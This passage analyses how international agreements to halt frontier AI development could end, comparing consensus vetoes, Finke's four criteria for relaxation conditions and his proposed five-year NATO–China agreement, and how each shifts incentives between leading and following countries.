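A ban that ends by consensus, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, gives each country a veto over restarting. Whichever country expected to do worse after the restart would have a reason to refuse, however good the safety evidence was. At first that country would be the follower, which would restart six months behind. If the follower spent the halt building data centres, the leader might refuse instead.

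The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence can be abused in the same way. A government can influence what its scientists say in public, and an authoritarian one can largely decide whether "strong public buy-in" exists. It could then keep the ban in place without admitting that it was protecting its position.

Lennart Finke studied this problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none of the treaties he surveyed named particular criteria that would end the treaty altogether. He judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by four criteria, in this order of importance:

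1. **Accuracy.** The condition should reflect the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** A country should have a plausible way out if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
4. **Precedent.** A similar condition should have worked in an earlier agreement.

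No condition does well on all four criteria. Finke rates progress in safety research and preparedness highly for accuracy, but this condition has little precedent. An expert council that judged this progress might also weigh the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safe. Developers who expected it to expire could spend the last months preparing to race.

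Finke recommends a compromise in which an agreement between the NATO countries and China would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. He includes the exit mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

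This plan largely reverses the veto. A country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out, while one that wanted to continue the halt would need the others' consent. In the worked case, the leader has more to gain from waiting because it would be ahead when development resumed. The United States might therefore find Finke's version easier to sign than the draft by Scher and colleagues, and China might find it harder.

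Finke suggests that the parties could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to lift the halt. If that group excluded China, the United States and its allies could lift the halt over China's objection, and China would hardly agree to that in advance. A shared capability threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to judge when the safeguards are good enough to restart, and a country with a veto over that judgement could prolong every halt.
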